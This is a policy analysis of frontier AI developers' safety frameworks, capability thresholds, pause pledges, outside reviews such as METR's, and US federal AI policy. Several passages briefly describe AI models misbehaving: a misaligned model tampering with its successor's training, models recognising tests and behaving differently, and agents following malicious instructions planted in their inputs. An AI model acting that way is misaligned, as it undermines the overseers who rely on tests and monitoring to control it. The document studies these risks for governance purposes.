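The usual reply to Stigler's argument is that frontier developers do not need regulation to keep competitors out. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said the idea "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already excludes nearly everyone. Only three of the 17 interviewees discussed using regulation against competitors, and most worried more about rules that were too weak. But one of those three gave a reason that no longer holds, which was that AI developers had not yet turned their products into a successful business. Now that they have, they have more to protect.

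Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture, because the companies making them would gain from weaker rules. They cite Andreessen Horowitz as one example. A self-interested accusation can still be true, and the same suspicion applies to Anthropic when it asks for regulation.

The safety side has also won little from the federal government, although it is alleged to control federal policy. Its supporters got a voluntary review in June, but the time allowed for it had been cut by two thirds, and Congress has not passed the tests they asked for. The order also did not clearly favour the large developers that had welcomed it. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order*, that the order gave the director of the National Security Agency enough discretion to "weaponize" the policy against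 companies such as Anthropic.

The large developers do not act as one group. OpenAI supported the May order while its president was financing Leading the Future. Semafor reported that the company was also seeking state regulation, which Leading the Future wants Congress to override. Google and Microsoft have also paid for positions in congressional offices, so the safety side is not alone in funding government staff.

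On the evidence so far, the companies and investors who oppose regulation have influenced federal policy more than the safety movement has. The charge against the movement is more convincing when it concerns priorities, because a foundation that pays for a congressional adviser helps decide which dangers the office hears about first. The charge also has some force when a company offers its own safety policy as the model for a law. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want to make their existing practices legally required, so that competitors have to match them while the large companies spend nothing more. Legislators could guard against this by checking whether a proposed rule would require its corporate supporters to do anything new.

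## How company safety frameworks work

When a company offers its own safety policy as a template for a law, that policy is usually its safety framework, a published document that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and explains what it will do if a model has one. Anthropic published the first in 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

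### Six steps from a harm to a release

Most frameworks share a design with six steps, and company staff make the decisions at nearly all of them.

1. **Name a severe harm.** The company chooses the disasters it wants to prevent, such as an attack with a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
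2. **Set a capability threshold.** Safety staff describe how capable a model would have to be to make that harm much more likely. Executives or directors approve the wording.
3. **Test for it.** The company's researchers run most of the tests, sometimes with hired specialists. They often use a version of the model trained without refusals, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer.
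4. **Apply safeguards.** These include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, and protection against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
5. **Decide on release.** Executives decide, usually on the advice of an internal safety group.
6. **Report.** The company publishes a system card, a document describing the model's abilities, test results and safeguards.

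At the fifth step, few people can overrule the executives. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create much of the danger.

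At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends ending the leadership's power to override the advisory group. At Google DeepMind, a forum called Launch Review approves model releases (Google, 2026). The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

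Anthropic's trustees can withhold approval in some cases, but none of the three companies gives outside testers a veto. A government can still step in, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release.

### Where the threshold idea came from

The idea came from researchers who test models. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues, proposed that developers test models for dangerous abilities and base decisions about training and release on the results. Its co-authors included Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

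METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, proposed a safety policy that companies could adopt. A company would say in advance which abilities its current safeguards could handle, and would stop if a model went beyond them. METR was then part of the Alignment Research Center, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. The team had already tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources.

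Anthropic consulted the team and published its policy in September 2023. The company borrowed numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and promised to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. OpenAI (2023) followed that December with a test version of its own framework, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Later that month, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers that had published one.

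Company safety frameworks are one of the clearer cases of researchers' influence, because their steps closely match those in the 2023 proposals. Governments also helped the frameworks spread, since several companies published theirs only after the Seoul summit. The idea suited the companies too, because a threshold lets a developer keep building until a test gives it a reason to stop, whereas the pause proposed in the March 2023 letter would have stopped everyone at once. The promise to pause has weakened more than the rest of the design. Since February 2026, Anthropic's firm promises to delay have covered only certain situations, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

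Researchers inside the companies have also shaped later versions of the frameworks. Anca Dragan, who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026, co-announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). Outside specialists design many of the tests. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, for example, helped create several that Anthropic uses to assess biological weapons risks.

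### How the companies' frameworks differ

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the most established frameworks. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. OpenAI's second version dates from April 2025, and in May 2026 the company said this version was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026.

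| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks with thresholds** | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research |
| **Lower threshold for biological weapons** | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat | Helps actors with limited resources enough to add severe harm |
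| **Use inside the company** | Regular reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks | Covers misaligned models used internally; the highest threshold requires safeguards during development | Covers large internal deployments that could speed up AI research |
| **Outside testers** | Outside review of reports is compulsory only in certain cases | Used if OpenAI wants deeper testing and a tester is available | Involved "where required or appropriate" |

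The three biological thresholds are very similar, and each depends on a word such as "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe" that the company interprets for itself. The frameworks differ more in the other risks they cover. Anthropic tests its models for hacking ability and restricts who can use it, but its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, saying the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing.

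OpenAI has since included manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the EU code requires developers to assess in every case. The code's drafters therefore seem to have brought back a risk that OpenAI had removed from its voluntary policy.

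Internal use matters because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has heard of it. A misaligned model that writes a company's code could tamper with the training of its successor. Anthropic has to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has already analysed, but this requirement doesn't stop it from using the model in the meantime. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model is in wide use among staff.

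Anthropic's rules on outside review are the most detailed of the three. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, need the trust's approval, and may publish criticism. But Anthropic must get a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information outsiders need to judge the risk. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

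Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta has since added provisions on loss of control. Under the first framework, Meta started from particular disasters and considered what part a model would play in each. If the model would "uniquely enable" a disaster and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. If the model would help significantly but not be enough by itself, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. Senior managers made the final decision. The Future of Life Institute has asked Meta to set up a way to audit whether it follows the framework.

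xAI used numbers. Its framework of August 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and allowed a release if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions. For loss of control, the model had to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. These limits are easy to check, but they measure whether a model refuses or lies, and say little about how much damage it could do if someone got around the refusals. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute could find no procedure at xAI that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release. It also found no test data on automated AI research.

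Some large developers have published no full framework. The Future of Life Institute's comparison, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China and Mistral in France. Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul promise. A company without a public framework may still test its models, but outsiders cannot tell which results would lead it to withhold a model.

### A biological weapons threshold in practice

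Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted users. The *System Card* (2026), which Anthropic published on 1 September, describes how the company tested the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic found it hard to be sure whether its recent models had this ability, so it treated them as if they did.

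CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists whom the work would otherwise require. The Responsible Scaling Policy gives some idea of the scale. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, there might be only hundreds of such specialists, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic collected several kinds of evidence:

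- **Expert ratings.** Specialists used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating from biologists was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0.
- **A planning exercise.** Five teams of biologists and experts in using language models had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.
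- **Virology tests.** On questions about viruses that included images, the model scored 0.58, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. It also narrowly passed Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on two long tasks about acquiring a pathogen, with 0.81 and 0.87. These tests relate to CB-1.
- **Designing RNA.** The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied a task that it had given to 57 skilled people since 2018. The model had to predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences would work and then design better ones. It beat the 75th percentile of the human participants at both, and the 90th at prediction.

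Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. It considered the automated tests necessary but not sufficient, and based its conclusion mainly on weaknesses people had noticed while working with the model. The model rarely produced original ideas and tended to return to the same design. It accepted weak plans until someone challenged them, and some of its figures for doses and yields were guesses. A team would need an expert to catch such mistakes, so the model could not replace that expert.

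No particular score would have reversed this verdict. Anthropic had set scores for "notable" performance on the automated tests, and the model passed several of them without crossing the threshold. Repeated expert ratings of 4 would presumably have counted heavily, since Anthropic pointed out that no expert had yet rated a model that highly. The planning exercise is the strongest evidence against the verdict. Anthropic accepted that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, although they only had to plan a defence on paper, not make anything work in a laboratory.

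Anthropic applied stricter safeguards than the verdict required. It used the usual CB-1 protections, such as filters, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security for the weights, but also restricted research biology that could serve both medicine and weapons. It had done the same for the previous version, whose filters initially blocked a lot of harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred areas such as virology and toxicology. Crossing CB-2 might therefore have changed fairly little for users. The policy would have required Anthropic to extend protections to a wider range of uses, which it had already begun to do, and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats.

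*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the model had probably not crossed the company's risk threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but found the evidence weak. Fewer than ten experts may have rated the model, and only three rated it on chemical weapons. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent check of its conclusion about chemical and biological weapons, although METR had tested the same model's ability to automate AI research.

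The next version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November and did somewhat better in a similar exercise. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without it, compared with 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2 but wanted Anthropic to explain what higher number would have met that threshold. Without such a number, a series of small improvements could carry a model past the threshold before anyone decides it has been crossed.

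### What the tests can miss

A poor result may mean that a model lacks an ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out. The experts who rated Mythos 5.1 generally used an earlier version without refusals, and Anthropic suspected that this version was somewhat weaker in the respects that decided the verdict. It said that this modestly reduced its confidence. The outside reviewers estimated that the human participants in the RNA task had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. In 2024, when Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step.

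More time and computing power would help with these problems, but not with a model that recognises a test and behaves differently. Developers also run out of tests that are hard enough. Recent Claude models had beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's tests of AI research, so the company did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied partly on the judgement of its own researchers, who had used the model and did not think it was close to replacing them. Anthropic (2026) had conceded in February that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

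Companies can deal with some of this uncertainty by assuming the worst. Anthropic does so for CB-1. OpenAI did something similar on 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks. This approach is safer than waiting for proof, but it works only if the company is willing to accept the drawbacks of the stronger safeguards.

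### Why companies keep thresholds flexible

Anthropic's first policy was more exact. It specified tests in advance, required them every three months, and called for a safety margin so that a model would not pass a threshold between tests. Anthropic relaxed all of this in October 2024. It argued that tests chosen in advance could miss new dangers or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The three-month schedule had also made teams rush through tests instead of improving them. In 2026, Anthropic stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models would need because it had found such lists "overly rigid".

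Even a numerical threshold has proved hard to define. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation. The company reworded the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, overall progress must be faster than in the past, not just much faster than it would have been without the model. Anthropic reasons that progress may continue at its old pace if AI's help only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere.

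Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5.2 should have counted as crossing this threshold. He cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. The estimate does not settle whether the model crossed the threshold, because faster research does not always produce equally faster progress. But Anthropic, which would have to bear the consequences of crossing the threshold, made it harder to cross in its July revision, at a time when it said it was seeing early signs of possible acceleration.

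Anthropic's reasons are good grounds for changing tests often, but weaker grounds for letting the company alone decide what the results mean. Other developers have the same problem. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, praised the stronger protection against theft by insiders but found that the framework still relied on internal judgement. The paper *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised OpenAI for not saying how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked.

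A company could keep its tests flexible and still give up some of this discretion by stating before each round of testing which results would change its mind, and by letting outsiders see the unpublished evidence before release. SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's periodic risk reports in this way, and the reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 decision want a similar review for every major model. Such a review would be harder to arrange for a release than for a periodic report, because a developer facing close competition may have only a few weeks between finishing a model and selling it.

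## Whether companies keep their promises

AI companies have made many voluntary promises since 2023, and letting outsiders review a model before release would be another. They have mostly kept their promises to publish something, though often late, but have weakened those that could force them to stop.

### Promises to governments

On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed with the White House on eight commitments. Among other things, they promised to test models before release with help from outside experts, to protect unreleased model weights against theft, and to publish a report on the abilities and limits of every significant new model. Nine more companies signed later. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, and no agency was responsible for checking that they kept them.

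In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score the 16 companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. A company could guard its weights well and still score zero if it disclosed nothing about how it did so, so a low score means that outsiders cannot confirm the company kept its promise, but does not prove that the promise was broken.

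The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks, all from these twenty signatories, so eight had not published one.

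xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which covered unspecified future models. It said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took six. Reports on individual models were also late or missing:

- **February 2025.** OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, about three weeks before its system card.
- **March 2025.** Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and published a short model card three weeks later. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them.
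- **April 2025.** OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and said that none was needed because it was not a frontier model.
- **July 2025.** xAI released Grok 4, which it called the world's most intelligent model, and published a model card six weeks later.

Google had called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental. Like OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1, this shows that whether a company has kept its promise depends heavily on who decides which releases the promise covers. The White House text covered "significant" releases, and the companies judged for themselves which ones were.

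A company can also publish a framework on time but promise very little in it. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

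### How the pause pledges changed

In Seoul, companies promised not to develop a model whose risks are intolerable. Several had a similar pause pledge in their own frameworks, but according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or voided theirs.

| | Earlier pledge | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 2023 and 2024: would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards | 2026: promises to delay only in two situations, which depend on its competitors |
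| **OpenAI** | 2023: would stop developing a model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards | 2025: halts development at the critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, but may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| **Google DeepMind** | 2024: would put development or release on hold, or take other steps, so that no model reached a threshold without suitable safeguards | 2025: its response "may involve" a hold, and its use of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |
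| **Meta** | 2025: would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled a disaster if it could not reduce the risk | 2026: weaker, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who also say that it leaves thresholds undisclosed |

OpenAI kept more of its original pledge than the other companies did. Before relaxing its requirements, it would have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind changed little more than a verb, but it now says only that it "may" pause, which is not a promise.

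Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its pledge had been the firmest. Under Anthropic's current policy, it promises to delay development and deployment in two cases:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- **Every leading competitor has strong safeguards.** Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

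If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

This leaves out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the list does not cover. Both promises also apply only to models that Anthropic itself has judged to have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Under the earlier policy, a model that could help make biological weapons could also have triggered a pause. Under the current policy, Anthropic promises particular protections for such models but does not promise to stop if those protections fall short.

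### The argument about pausing alone

Anthropic describes the problem as one of collective action, because the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. In its view, if the careful ones stop, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

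Anthropic gave two further reasons when it announced the change in February 2026. First, it had hoped that governments and rivals would act once a model reached a threshold, but the test results were too ambiguous to persuade them. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It had also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, some safeguards may be impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

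Other statements focused more on competition. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Critics reply that the pledge was valuable only because it would hold under competition. If each company's restraint depends on everyone else's, one careless developer can release them all from their promises. Stuart Russell, one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, says in the institute's summary that companies used to promise safety measures appropriate to each new system and now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Another reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry.

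People also dispute what Anthropic had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, an Anthropic employee points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The employee concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise. A critic replied to the post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that Anthropic staff had told them more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. The employee is right about the text, but people who joined or trusted Anthropic because of what its staff told them have good reason to feel misled.

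The argument against pausing alone is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If a rival already sells an unprotected model that can help make a biological weapon, an attacker will use that one, and Anthropic's pause would prevent little. But each company that builds a model that could escape its control adds another chance of an accident, even if a rival has already built one. Yet Anthropic's remaining promises apply to automated AI research, one of the abilities most closely connected with loss of control.

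Anthropic added some obligations. If it justifies going ahead partly because others create the danger anyway, its report must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The report would make the decision public, though probably too late to change it.

### The AI Safety Index

The most widely reported comparison of companies' conduct is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

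| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 |

The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports, test results and answers to a survey, which five of the nine companies completed. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area and then averaged the six area grades.

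This method gives openness a lot of weight. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information and its D+ for preparing against existential danger counted equally towards its overall grade. No company did better than D+ on existential danger, and six of the nine failed. For a reader who cares mainly about catastrophe, those grades are therefore more useful than the overall ranking.

According to the index, none of the nine companies had run a trial with human participants to see how much its flagship model helped them cause harm. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said that testers did not finish until the model had been widely used inside the company for some time.

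The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say about themselves and cannot easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Another limitation is that the institute campaigns on the issue. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company endorsed the institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several reviewers, including Russell, have serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises companies that publish their weights and let customers add their own safety controls.

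These objections affect the grades more than the findings. Two indicators out of 37 cannot explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, and anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. But a panel of people who share LeCun's views would presumably have given little weight to existential risk, and the overall grades would have been quite different.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

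METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go deeper, because METR can see material that the public cannot. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models up to 15 July, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI as low. In February, Anthropic had rated it very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

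Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment of that rating, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes.

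They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a rise in risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Their conclusion about the low risk is only temporarily reassuring, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

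METR had much better access for its next review, which covered the same report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold by then.

METR had better access but could not publish everything it saw. Alongside the review, it published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but readers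 of the study have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

Outside review has led to at least one correction. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

The current science limits what reviews of this kind can show. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before anyone has settled what an auditor should measure. Companies rarely make claims about risk that an outsider could clearly disprove, and a model may do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to pass such tests. This is a good reason to publish more of the evidence, so that more researchers can work on the methods, but a weaker reason to delay audits,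 because METR found the gaps in Anthropic's reasoning without a settled method.

### Why some promises last longer

It helps if outsiders can see whether a company has kept its promises. A missing system card is obvious on the day a model is released, and journalists ask about it. Other promises can lapse without the public noticing. In July 2023 OpenAI promised Sutskever and Leike's team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Fortune reported that the team never got it, but not until May 2024, after both men had resigned. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations with the model for eleven months. The public learned of this because Anthropic disclosed it.

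Companies also tend to keep promises while they are easy to keep, and often revise them shortly before they become hard to keep. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security standard so that it no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released the first model to which it applied that standard. The company argued that the dangers the standard addressed did not depend on theft by employees. That may be true, but it had not made the change while the standard was still hypothetical. The pause pledges and the bans on military work followed a similar pattern, and all four companies in the pledge table relaxed their military bans between 2024 and 2026.

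Companies can keep a promise even when it hurts their business. Anthropic has kept its biological filters even though they blocked legitimate research and annoyed paying customers. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop the filters by making them a condition for launching a model. Staff therefore had a definite task and a deadline, and the company could meet the requirement without stopping for long. A pledge to pause gives staff no comparable task, and the executives who would have to carry it out would also bear the commercial loss.

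In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, listed the end of the pause pledge among Anthropic's failings. Amodei replied that the company had needed the flexibility, and that in the past year it had done more that was good for safety at a commercial cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, mostly accepts that those sacrifices were real. They included strict biological filters, a delay to Mythos and support for California's frontier AI law. But Anthropic chose most of them at the time instead of promising them in advance, so they are evidence of its intentions more than of how well it keeps promises.

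Putting a promise into law is the surest way to make it last. California, New York and the EU now require frontier developers to publish frameworks, so a company can no longer simply withdraw one. California has already had to deal with alleged breaches. But these laws preserve only the promises a company puts in the required document. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Its more ambitious promises remain in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company is free to revise.

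## US federal policy

No federal law requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, as California's law does and New York's will from 1 January 2027. The federal government tests frontier models only because their developers agree to it, and President Trump's main order on the subject disclaims any plan to license them. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used an export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market in one evening.

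### From Biden's order to voluntary testing

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require developers to report safety test results for the largest models. Boak (2024) announced the start of reporting the following January in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The order did not let the government block a model if the results were alarming.

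Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and asked for an "AI Action Plan" instead, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) recounts. Congress had never passed the order's reporting duty into law, so Trump could end it by revoking the order.

The government kept its AI testing body but changed its name. The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute under Biden, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before release. The department renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

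CAISI tests models for national security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. It can test a model without the developer's agreement if anyone can download the weights. In an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published in September 2025, CAISI found that agents built on one of them were far more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

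For a recent chemistry test, CAISI chose the subject and Scale AI wrote 600 questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the roughly 30 frontier models tested were right about half the time, and the best about 67% of the time. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. The test was the first from a partnership announced 20 months earlier, which is slow for a field where a new model may appear every few months.

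The researchers who proposed such tests in 2023 wanted a company's decision to go ahead to depend on the results. CAISI can run the tests but has no power to act on what it finds.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The June order began with a company's discovery, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, as Fortune (2026) reported. Trump signed it twelve days after cancelling the May draft. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three operative sections, the second of them in three parts, and some general provisions:

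- **Section 2, cyber defence.** Agencies have 30 days to start strengthening the government's own systems. The Treasury forms a clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.
- **Section 3(a), the benchmark.** Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified way to measure how good models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
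- **Section 3(b), early access.** The same agencies design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help to choose those partners.
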